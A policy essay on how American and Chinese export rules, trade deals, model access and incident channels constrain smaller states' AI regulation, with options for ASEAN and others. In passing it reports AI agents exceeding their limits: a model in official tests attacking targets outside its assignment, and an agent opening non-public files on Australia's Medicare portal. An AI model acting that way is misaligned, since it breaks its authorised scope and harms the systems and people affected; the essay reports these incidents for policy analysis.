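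The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The tiers are therefore good evidence that officials in Washington planned to trade chips for alignment with the United States, but they don't show that any government changed a law to get the chips.

Older licensing rules stayed in place, and the administration has since negotiated with large buyers separately. In November 2025 it approved chip sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. G42's chief executive had told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In this case chip access narrowed a buyer's choice of suppliers, but the case did not involve safety rules.

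In August 2025, President Trump threatened higher tariffs and restrictions on American chips for countries that had digital taxes, or digital services and markets laws he considered discriminatory. He did not name AI safety laws, but a legislator drafting one would have reason to wonder whether it would be targeted next.

### The American export packages

The US government also tries to influence which AI other countries buy. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, partly to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. US diplomats offer foreign buyers packages of hardware, data services, models, security and applications, each from a group of companies.

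The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the conditions. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally be American, and American owners should normally hold at least 51 per cent of the company behind the model. No company from a "country of concern", which includes China, may take part as a member, a subcontractor or a local partner. So a Malaysian firm with a Chinese majority owner could not install the system in Kuala Lumpur, even if it was the best qualified in the country.

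Other foreign companies can supply the main hardware or the models only in exceptional cases, and only for their home market. For example, South Korea's Naver might provide the model in a package for South Korea, but not in one for Indonesia. Ownership rules are somewhat looser for open-weight models, which anyone can download, as long as they are not Chinese.

In return, the companies may get help from American diplomats, referrals for federal financing and faster review of export licences, though neither these benefits nor the licences themselves are guaranteed. Faster review would probably help a lot, since Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) mentions reported licensing backlogs.

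The programme received 78 applications by its deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups, led by 19 companies, in mid-November. The department now calls the programme the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. A second phase, for single deals that need not cover all five layers, opened for applications on 30 November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

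None of the published conditions requires the buyer's government to change its AI law or to stop buying Chinese products elsewhere. The effect on regulation would come later. Salesforce's package runs on its cloud architecture on US infrastructure. If Kenya bought it for its hospitals and the African Union then agreed that health data must stay on African servers, Kenya would have to renegotiate the contract, pay for a redesign or ask for an exception, so it might prefer to argue against the rule.

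This is still a prediction, because the packages have been on offer for only a few weeks. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the programme for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If their worry is justified, the programme has so far given Washington less leverage than its stated aims suggest.

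### What the trade agreements require

The trade agreements set out demands in writing. On 26 October 2025, the day ASEAN's leaders adopted their declaration on an AI safety network, Malaysia and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in the same city. The United States would keep a 19 per cent tariff on most Malaysian goods and exempt some, while Malaysia would accept a long list of commitments, several of which could affect AI rules. The quotations come from The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

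| Article | What Malaysia would have to do | What it could make harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.2 | Avoid measures that "discriminate against U.S. digital services" and let business data cross "trusted borders" | Keeping data in the region, or lighter duties for local developers |
| 3.3 | Consult Washington before any new digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" | A binding AI agreement with China |
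| 3.4 | Not make access to a technology, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" a condition of doing business | Routine official testing of models before sale |
| 5.2 | "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" | An independent policy on chips |

Article 3.4 matters most for safety. Suppose Malaysia required frontier developers to let a regulator test each new model before sale. An American developer could object under Article 3.4 that Malaysia was demanding access to its technology as a condition of doing business. Malaysia could point to an exception that lets regulators obtain source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination". That exception would help after an accident, but it fits routine testing less well and does not mention model weights or confidential test results.

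The agreement would leave Malaysia some freedom to set its own rules. Article 3.4 exempts government purchases, so a public hospital could still refuse to buy a model that lacks independent test results. A footnote to Article 3.2 also confirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest. But the agreement provides no court to settle disputes. If consultations failed, the United States could act under its own law, for example by raising tariffs. Even a doubtful legal objection from an American company might therefore make Malaysian officials cautious.

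The clauses could reach beyond Malaysia because ASEAN decides by consensus. *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered* (2026), by Public Citizen, an American consumer group that opposes the deals, lists seven countries with reciprocal trade agreements, including three ASEAN members: Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia. If any of the three decided that a proposed regional testing rule would break its commitments to the United States, it could block the rule for all eleven members.

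Malaysian ministers rejected the charge that they had signed away their sovereignty. In Malay Mail's *‘Not mandatory, just consultation’* (2025), Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, stressed that Article 3.3 requires consultation, not American approval. He was right about Article 3.3, but Article 5.3 allows Washington to end the whole agreement and restore the earlier tariff if Malaysia makes a free trade or preferential economic agreement that threatens essential American interests and consultations fail. Whether a digital agreement would count is debatable, so Malaysia could sign one but might face the earlier tariff again.

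Indonesia's agreement, signed on 19 February 2026, cut a threatened tariff from 32 per cent to 19. It contains a similar duty to consult on digital trade deals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). It goes further on equipment, because Indonesia may use only communications suppliers that do not compromise the security of its networks, satellites and undersea cables, and must consult Washington about suppliers that fall short, as The Jakarta Post's *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal* (2026) explains. Indonesian civil society and industry groups warned that the agreement could weaken local control over data, according to Khalisha's *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control* (2026).

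### Signed but not in force

The day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump had exceeded his authority in imposing the tariffs behind these deals. Malaysia had signed its agreement but not ratified it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt assessing developments after Trump's tariffs struck down* (2026). The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date.

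The agreement was still unratified in late November, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* (2026), so the clauses in the table do not bind Malaysia at present. Some outlets had earlier reported that Malaysia had withdrawn. WTO Center's *Malaysia is the first country to cancel the US tariff agreement* (2026) relays a claim that the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had described the agreement as no longer in force. But in July Johari promised to consult members of parliament before any decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026), which suggests that Malaysia had not withdrawn.

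Washington is also applying pressure through proposed tariffs. On 25 November the US Trade Representative ruled that 14 economies had unreasonable policies on excess manufacturing capacity. The proposed tariff for Malaysia is up to 18 per cent, but it could rise to 25 per cent if Washington finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory, according to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Indonesia and Cambodia face the same alternative rate. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (2026) reports that the US government has also asked for comments on how far the reciprocal trade agreements resolve its complaints.

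Johari is using Malaysia's signature as a defence. The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027* (2026) quotes him as arguing, "You promised us a 19% tariff rate". He has until early 2027 to win that argument, and offering to ratify would presumably help.

This is strong evidence of pressure, but the American complaint is about factories, and no published demand concerns Malaysia's AI rules. The same agreement sets the tariff rate and contains the digital clauses, so a government that ratifies it to protect its exporters also accepts limits on AI regulation, perhaps without much debate about them. Malaysia's refusal to ratify for more than a year also shows that a government can sign under pressure and still resist afterwards.

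### Who can use or test the strongest models

Developers restricted several of their most capable models in 2026, mainly because the models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners it named, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were American. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September, though Axios reported that it limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

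A bank in Nairobi outside such a group cannot use the strongest model to check its own systems. It benefits if Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, but nobody repairs the software the bank wrote itself. The restriction may still be sensible, since wider access would also give criminals more chances to obtain the model.

Official testing is almost as uneven. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3 per cent. The institute published these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. British officials could therefore study the problem earlier than officials in Jakarta or Accra, who had to wait for the publication.

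Most smaller states have neither the EU AI Office's legal power to demand access nor the British institute's partnerships with developers, so they would find it hard to enforce a rule requiring evaluation before release. The developer could decline to sell there, and the country might lose the model without finding out whether it was dangerous.

The two-week cutoff of Anthropic's models in June showed that the US government can withdraw access altogether, even from allies. A cutoff of that length can cause real harm to a ministry that runs a service on one of these models.

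The cutoff proves that Washington controls access to American models, but it would be evidence of pressure on regional rules only if officials had offered to restore access in exchange for changing one. Its lasting effect may be on the decisions of governments outside the United States. A government that has lost access once could decide to avoid annoying Washington or to depend less on American models.

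### The files on the Medicare portal

A country can also depend on a developer to tell it when something has gone wrong on its territory. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days later.

During those 84 days, Australian officials could not look for the flaw that had let the agent in, check whether anyone else had used it, or decide whether to warn patients. Evidence can also be lost during a delay, since many organisations delete their access logs after a few months.

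Australian law already requires organisations to report breaches of the data they hold, but an agency cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. The Seoul promise to share details with a company's home government would not have helped Australia much either, because OpenAI's home government is the US government.

If Australia had copied the EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and OpenAI had noticed the intrusion at once, the report would have been due by 23 June, 79 days before the government was told. If OpenAI had first noticed it on 1 September, the rule would have required the report only four days sooner than the government was told.

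A useful reporting duty would therefore need three parts. Developers would have to monitor their agents and keep the records, so that they find intrusions quickly. They would have to notify the government of the affected country, because a report under the EU Code goes to the AI Office, which need not pass it to the Australian government. The reporting threshold would also have to cover cases like this one. Otherwise, a company could argue that opening some files was not a "serious" breach, especially if nobody could show that the agent had copied or changed anything.

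The influence in the Medicare case was indirect. Legislators usually write reporting rules after incidents they know about, so a developer that controls the news of an incident also affects when demand for a rule begins. There was no bargain, and the delay alone does not show that OpenAI or the US government meant to keep Australia from regulating. Australia is a close American ally and a member of the international testing network, so a country with fewer contacts in California and Washington would be unlikely to hear sooner than Australia did.

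### An incident channel for two countries

The United States and China have begun arranging to give each other early warning of AI incidents. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

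The US-China channel could make everybody safer. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese electricity network, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack by the US government, and Vietnam would also benefit from avoiding that crisis. But Vietnam would have no place in the channel and no right to a warning if the agent broke into a Vietnamese network.

Phar and Li (2026) make this complaint for Southeast Asia in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*. They accept that the hotline can manage crises between the superpowers but expect it to leave the region exposed to "the collateral damage of frontier tech". They are commentators and do not speak for a government. The Thai prime minister's call for a common ASEAN strategy comes close to an official version of the complaint, although he was not necessarily responding to the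 dialogue.

The dialogue might also weaken smaller states' bargaining position. Indonesia can ask for better terms when the United States and China compete for its business. If the two agreed on what counts as a serious incident or an acceptable test, Indonesia would find it harder to use their rivalry to get better terms, and regional bodies would face pressure to adopt a definition they had not helped write. The two countries have not announced any such standard, and the more immediate loss is information.

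### What China offers

China relies more on invitations than on conditions in its approach to smaller states. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presents its governance proposals as giving developing countries a greater say, and it opposes exclusive groups that keep others from developing AI. This position appeals to governments that had no part in the Seoul Declaration and fits quite well with the African Union's emphasis on access and development.

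As host, China would have considerable influence over an organisation's staff, agenda and choice of projects. This would probably shift the emphasis of safety rules. Members could spend their limited time on training and infrastructure and give less attention to when a developer should halt, even if China did not oppose a duty to halt.

China is already expanding its AI cooperation with ASEAN. At their summit on 16 November 2026, the two sides named 2027 the Year of AI cooperation, according to *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The article's examples of cooperation include a bilingual system for detecting disease early on the border with Vietnam, and satellite and drone monitoring of crops in Laos and Cambodia. A scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told the paper that ASEAN countries could take part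 in China's work on international AI governance. The article mentions no conditions on the cooperation, but a state-run newspaper would be unlikely to report any.

Open-weight models give China a different kind of influence. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download many of their models. Once a ministry in Vientiane has a copy on its own servers, neither Beijing nor the developer can switch it off, so the ministry is better protected against a sudden cutoff than an Anthropic customer. But it still depends on the developer for the next version. Singapore's SEA-LION project, for example, built one of its recent models on Alibaba's Qwen. A Southeast Asian model built on a Chinese one might also be unacceptable in an American export package, depending on how Washington applied its ban on Chinese open-weight models.

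Open-weight models are hard for regional bodies to regulate, whatever country they come from. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model from its website, but cannot recall downloaded copies. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do afterwards, so duties to monitor use and report incidents are much less effective. A region that relies heavily on such models would have to shift more responsibility to deployers.

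Some Southeast Asian governments are uneasy about relying on either power. After meeting ASEAN's digital ministers in January 2026, Japan's communications minister said that many countries wanted to avoid "excessive reliance on foreign systems", according to The Nation (Thailand) (2026). Japan was offering to help build models in local languages, so he had a reason to emphasise the concern.

Loans and construction create dependence that lasts longer. In 2021, Senegal opened a national data centre built with a Chinese loan and Huawei's technical help, and its president ordered ministries to move their data there. If West African governments agreed on security rules that excluded Huawei equipment, Senegal would have to replace much of the centre while still repaying the loan. *How China Lends*, a 2021 study by Anna Gelpern and colleagues of 100 Chinese loan contracts, found clauses that could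 let lenders influence a borrower's policies, such as rights to cancel the loan and demand early repayment. The study did not show that China had used such a clause to change a technology law.

China has openly threatened other countries over trade. In April 2025 its commerce ministry warned that it would retaliate against any country that made a deal with Washington at China's expense. After Malaysia signed its agreement that October, the ministry told Malaysian officials that it had grave concerns about parts of the text, Reuters reported. Malaysia could therefore face a 25 per cent American tariff if Washington finds its commitments unsatisfactory, but following them too closely could bring an unspecified Chinese response.

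## How smaller states protect their ability to decide

The threats Malaysia faces would matter less if it could cheaply replace what the United States or China supplies. Governments often call this goal "AI sovereignty", but they disagree about how much of an AI system a country must own to make its own decisions.

### Owning every layer or being able to choose

In its most ambitious form, AI sovereignty means that a country owns everything from the chips to the applications. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, called this unrealistic for most countries in a speech in Jakarta on 17 June 2026. She wanted governments to concentrate on governing AI effectively, choosing their own technology partners and building strong AI industries at home (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*).

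A factory for the most advanced chips costs around $20 billion, more than Laos's whole economy produces in a year. Even the United States does not own every layer of the chip supply chain, since a Taiwanese company makes most of Nvidia's best chips with Dutch machines.

But a government can choose its supplier freely and still be unable to switch to another. When the US government cut off access to Anthropic's strongest models that same month, a ministry that had chosen Anthropic in a fair competition lost its service like everyone else, unless it had another model ready. Free choice of supplier therefore protects a state only if it can switch, and it should probably practise switching before a cutoff.

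Singapore also has its own reasons to prefer Teo's definition. As a business hub, it gains when data and software cross borders freely. It is also rich enough to attract competing suppliers, while Laos has fewer offers to choose from.

### Building, adapting or renting a model

Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages, is a good test of whether a small state can replace a supplier. AI Singapore, the national programme behind it, trained the first version from scratch in 2023. The larger of that version's two models had 7 billion parameters and took 22 days to train on 256 Nvidia A100 chips, or about 135,000 chip-hours.

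In 2024 AI Singapore started from Meta's Llama 3 instead and trained it further on regional text. This took 64 newer chips two days, or about 3,100 chip-hours. Even if each newer chip did three times as much work per hour, adapting Llama took about a fifteenth as much computing. AI Singapore later built versions on Google's Gemma and, in November 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen.

There seems to be no published figure for the cost of each switch. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the computing for the move to Llama would have cost about $9,000. Salaries, data and testing must have cost far more, since Singapore budgeted S$70 million (about US$52 million) for the wider language model programme in December 2023. Much of the regional text can be reused, but AI Singapore has to retrain and retest after each switch, and companies that want the new version have to recheck their own products.

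The table compares this with renting access and with building a large model from scratch, as Swiss public institutions did with Apertus in 2025. The dollar figures are again based on $3 per chip-hour and exclude staff and data costs.

| Option | Example | Computing for training | What the state controls | Main remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build | Apertus, 70 billion parameters | About 6 million chip-hours, or $18 million | The weights, the training data and the licence | The model falls behind, and its successor needs foreign chips |
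| Adapt | SEA-LION on Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | About 3,100 chip-hours, or $9,000 | Its own copy and its additions | The original developer stops publishing new versions |
| Rent | A ministry using an American model | None | Whatever the contract allows | The supplier or its government cuts off access |

Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens) its training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Switzerland's spending gave it control and transparency, but Apertus is well behind the strongest commercial models.

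Renting access to a model is often cheapest for a small user. Suppose a ministry answers a million questions a month, each using 2,000 tokens, at $5 per million tokens. It would pay $10,000 a month. Running an open model on eight chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $17,500, so the ministry would be paying an extra $90,000 a year to insure against a cutoff. It could reduce that expense by renting the stronger model for daily use and keeping an open one tested and ready for essential services.

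AI Singapore can replace the suppliers behind its SEA-LION model. It moved from Meta to Google and Alibaba without needing anyone's permission. Baharudin reports more than 200,000 downloads of the model. But all three suppliers are American or Chinese, so Singapore can play them off against each other while still depending on those two countries.

Adapting a model can also damage its safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training, even on harmless examples, could make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. A state that adapts an open model therefore takes over part of the developer's safety work.

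### Working with several powers at once

ASEAN practised multi-alignment with China, Japan and the United States over two days in Manila in November 2026.

ASEAN and China's plans for AI cooperation are mostly about using AI. China proposed the Year of AI Cooperation that the two sides set for 2027, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, welcomed the proposal, according to CNA's *Practical cooperation in digital domain, AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN, China*. Premier Li Qiang also offered what China calls "AI plus" cooperation, Global Times reports. The two sides already had an AI application centre in Nanning, China, which opened in September 2025 and offers open-source services, according to People's Daily's *China, ASEAN pledge to strengthen AI cooperation* (2025).

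The next day, Japan and ASEAN launched an AI Safety and Security Partnership. Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026) describes its purpose as addressing new risks from AI's rapid development. The partnership involves exchanging information and good practice, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Russian outlet 72 News. This could help if Japanese testers found a weakness that also affected Thai hospitals. Nothing reported so far would oblige Japan to share what it knows, or give ASEAN access to an unreleased model.

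The terms are clearer in an earlier text, the first joint statement on AI by the digital ministers of ASEAN and Japan, adopted in January. It commits them to safe and trustworthy AI while "respecting ASEAN’s initiative and independence", in the version from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. It also supports discussion of each country's own AI strategy and rules, so it does not push members towards a single law. The wording favours ASEAN, but Japan proposed the statement, so it may have been a courtesy rather than a concession that ASEAN had to win.

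Cambodia gained something more concrete from Japan in January, when the two governments agreed to develop a Khmer language model, according to The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative*. This gives Cambodia an alternative to waiting for an American or Chinese company to improve its models' Khmer. An article on Fulcrum, a Singaporean commentary site, describes such projects as part of a wider plan to develop local talent instead of relying on foreign models. According to the summary in VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan envision joint AI development*, the article regards the projects as a "strategic buffer" against the rivalry between the United States and China, "at least temporarily".

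"Temporarily" is a sensible qualification, because Japan also depends on American chips and was covered by the June cutoff. Japan's help also has a political side. The leaders' joint statement in Manila expressed concern about economic coercion, which Jiji Press took as a reference to China. ASEAN accepted that sentence a day after agreeing to the AI year with Beijing. This is fairly good evidence that ASEAN can keep both partners, at least while neither asks for much.

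Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi presented autonomy as part of Japan's offer. At a separate summit with five Mekong countries, she promised to help them strengthen "their freedom to decide for themselves", according to News' *ASEAN, Japan hold 29th summit in Manila, pledge stronger cooperation* (2026).

The Business Times' *Trump courts Asean leaders with minerals, energy, arms* reports that President Trump also offered ASEAN cooperation on AI. The firmest arrangements, however, were with the Philippines alone. The Philippines agreed to work with the United States to supply its "sovereign cloud" with American technology through the US export programme. Tulsa Today's *Historic Economic Deals In Asia* (2026), which relays the White House's account, also lists a $63 million project to modernise the Philippine defence department's cloud for AI.

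That same week, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said that ASEAN should not "just be customers to the AI revolution", according to Daily Tribune's *Marcos cites DEFA, power grid as chairship milestones* (2026). The Philippines can be a customer and still keep its autonomy if it holds the encryption keys, can export its data and has somewhere else to run the services. Without those terms, it would have little control over the cloud, even if the cloud is called sovereign.

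Thailand's experience shows the limits of multi-alignment for a single country. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul welcomed China's planned AI cooperation organisation (The Nation, *Anutin calls for people-first AI governance on global stage*, 2026). In August he urged ASEAN to find more partners among middle powers and developing countries to avoid depending on any single source (The Nation, *Anutin urges stronger ASEAN unity amid global challenges*). He and Trump then signed a joint statement in Manila recording the "substantial conclusion" of their trade talks.

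Good relations with both the United States and China did not exempt Thailand from chip controls. On 17 November, ETV Bharat (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had begun to require special licences for advanced chips going to Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop the chips reaching China. If the report is right, good relations with Beijing may even be a disadvantage for a country that wants American chips, because officials in Washington will worry more about where the chips end up.

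### Sharing computers, testers and purchases

Small states can also buy together what none could afford alone. The EU's supercomputing programme split the budget of about €200 million for LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, with Finland and nine other European countries, including Estonia and Iceland. The programme allocates half the machine's time to users across Europe, and the participating countries divide the rest according to what they paid. Finnish researchers used LUMI to train Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model for Finnish and English.

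Iceland could hardly have bought a supercomputer like LUMI by itself, so sharing one expanded what it could do. Sharing also means less control, because a small contributor gets a small share and may have to wait for it. LUMI runs on chips from AMD, an American company, so its owners would still depend on American export policy when they replaced it.

ASEAN has no shared machine of this kind. Instead, Singapore pays for common resources, and Teo has promised more money for language models, governance toolkits and training. This funding is easier to arrange than joint ownership, but Singapore can decide when to end it. Members could also share specialist testers through ASEAN AI Safe once it has staff.

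Joint purchasing has a better record in medicine than in AI. Nine small members of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States have bought medicines together since the 1980s. A survey of 20 common medicines in 2001–02 found that the joint price was 44 per cent below what countries paid separately.

No group of small states seems to have bought AI in this way yet, and it might be harder than buying medicines. The same antibiotic works in Dominica and Grenada, and the same English-language chatbot for clinics might too. Vietnam and Timor-Leste would need chatbots in different languages, and probably different rules on data. They could still agree on shared contract terms, such as a right to incident reports, and let each ministry choose its own product.

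### Small states at the United Nations

Small states are numerous, which gives them more influence at the UN than in a trade negotiation. Singapore founded the Forum of Small States there in 1992, and it now has 108 members. In September 2024 its digital branch, the Digital Forum of Small States, published an AI playbook prepared by Singapore and Rwanda. The playbook collects members' advice on subjects such as skills, infrastructure and safety. A small ministry can use it to learn what others have tried, but the playbook does not commit members to any joint demands.

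The UN's new AI bodies offer smaller states more formal influence. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution that created them, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in August 2025. The bodies are a 40-expert Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, starting in Geneva in July 2026.

Two clauses help smaller states. The first allows no more than two panel members to share a nationality or an affiliation, so the United States and China cannot fill the panel with their own researchers. The second requires one of the two co-chairs to come from a developing country. Developing countries had pressed for balanced representation, and a small state was co-leading the talks, so it is reasonable to credit them in part for these clauses. Giving them full credit would require evidence from the negotiating record of who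 proposed each clause.

Those clauses survived opposition from the United States, a leading AI power, which voted against the panel's members in February 2026. The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2. But the resolution also requires the panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive" and excludes military uses. The experts could therefore explain how likely a model is to help with a biological weapon, but they could not tell its developer to halt. An independent assessment would still be valuable to governments such as those of Ghana and Fiji, which have no access to unreleased models.

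Caribbean and Pacific states have less AI policy of their own. UNESCO published a policy roadmap for the Caribbean in 2021. Pacific ministers agreed on digital cooperation in the 2023 Lagatoi Declaration, which mostly covers more basic needs such as connectivity and cybersecurity.

Both regions have more experience of negotiating treaty language on climate than on AI. The Alliance of Small Island States campaigned for years for an international treaty to include a 1.5°C limit on warming, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 commits governments to "pursuing efforts" towards it. Average global warming in 2024 exceeded 1.5°C. The campaign gave small islands a standard for judging large emitters but did not make those emitters comply. An AI threshold agreed at the UN could have the same weakness.

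### What a small market can demand

Governments can also make access to their market conditional. In January 2026, Indonesia blocked Grok, a chatbot made by the American developer xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines within the week. xAI restricted the image feature, and all three countries had restored access by early February.

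The blocks probably helped, and the three governments acted without waiting for ASEAN to reach consensus. But regulators in Britain, the EU and California were pressing xAI at the same time, so the result was not due to Southeast Asia alone. The demand was also fairly easy to meet, because xAI had to restrict only one feature, whereas a rule on severe risks might require it to delay an entire model.

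Canada had less success with a 2023 law that required large platforms to pay news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from its Canadian services and had not restored it two years later. Meta did this even though Canada is much richer than most smaller states.

When smaller states join forces to require a safety test, agreeing on one test matters as much as the number of countries. Suppose a test costs a developer $3 million and the developer makes $1 million a year in Ghana. It would probably leave if Ghana alone required the test. If ten countries with similar markets required it and accepted the same result, the developer would lose $10 million a year by refusing, so the test would be worth taking. If each country insisted on its own test, the tests would cost $30 million in total, and the developer might leave all ten.

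Public purchasing carries less risk because a supplier that dislikes the terms can decline the contract without withdrawing its product from the public. A small health ministry acting alone could reasonably ask for control of patients' records, tests in local languages and prompt notice of any intrusion. It would have to accept fewer bidders and perhaps a higher price. Several governments acting together could more realistically demand access to confidential results on severe risks.

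No contract can stop the US government from ordering a supplier to cut off foreign customers. But a contract can require the supplier to return a ministry's data in a usable form and to help the ministry maintain a backup model, which would have been useful in June.

### Whether to leave frontier developers alone

Because of this kind of weakness, Anton Leicht advises states without frontier developers to govern deployment and not try to constrain development.

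If Peru blocked a model, Peruvian companies would probably suffer more than the developer. Officials who draft an unenforceable duty to halt also have less time for hospitals, schools and banks. Small states have won symbolic rules against powerful ones before without changing much. In 2017, 122 governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

One reply is that Leicht's advice requires a clearer boundary between development and deployment than exists. Conditions on deployers can also affect developers, as may have happened with Grok. For example, if a hospital must obtain independent test results before buying a model, the model's developer has a reason to commission the tests. This incentive is strongest when many buyers ask for the same results, and weak when the developer has no serious competitor.

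Some smaller states also control something that developers need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could in principle slow every frontier developer. But the Dutch government restricted exports of these machines to China after years of American pressure, which suggests that even a state with this much leverage may end up using it to serve a larger ally's policy. Few other states have comparable leverage, so this kind of protection is much less useful to a country such as Peru.

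The strongest objection to Leicht's position is that a model can harm a country where nobody has deployed it. Australian rules for deployers, however well written, could not have stopped the OpenAI agent that opened files on Australia's Medicare portal, because it was not working for an Australian hospital. Governments also need a reporting duty that binds developers.

Leicht is probably right that a smaller state acting alone should not expect to make OpenAI halt, but smaller states should not ignore development altogether. A government can spend most of its effort on deployers and still support a joint demand for incident reports or a shared safety test, since joining takes much less work than leading.

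### When regional leaders narrow the choices

When states act as a region, some decisions can move from Washington or Beijing to a larger neighbour. In ASEAN, Singapore wrote the frameworks behind the regional guides, builds the best-known regional model and will chair the group in 2027. Teo wants to use that year to make it easier to move data across borders and to align members' approaches to AI governance. This would help a Singaporean company that operates in six countries, but Laos might prefer to keep more data at home while it builds its own industry.

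The Philippines had different interests from Singapore too. Millions of Filipinos depend on call centres and other outsourced work, and in January 2024 the speaker of the House of Representatives said the country would propose a legal framework for AI when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. In *ASEAN's Approach to AI Governance*, Wang contrasted this plan with ASEAN's business-friendly approach and cited an estimate that generative AI endangered about 1.6 million jobs in the outsourcing industry. The Philippines' year as chair ended with a digital trade agreement and more voluntary guidance. This does not prove that other members blocked the legal framework, because the Philippine government may have changed its mind, but ASEAN's way of working made a binding AI law unlikely from the start.

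Timor-Leste, the newest member, had even less influence because it joined ASEAN in October 2025, after the others had adopted the AI guide, its supplement on generative AI and the roadmap. With about 1.4 million people and few AI specialists, it will find accepting those texts easier than renegotiating them.

Consensus gives Timor-Leste and Laos some protection, since either can refuse a new rule. Anutin argued in August that ASEAN should apply consensus more flexibly to respond faster. But if a few willing members went ahead with an incident-reporting system, they could settle its format and definitions before Laos had trained anyone to join the discussion.
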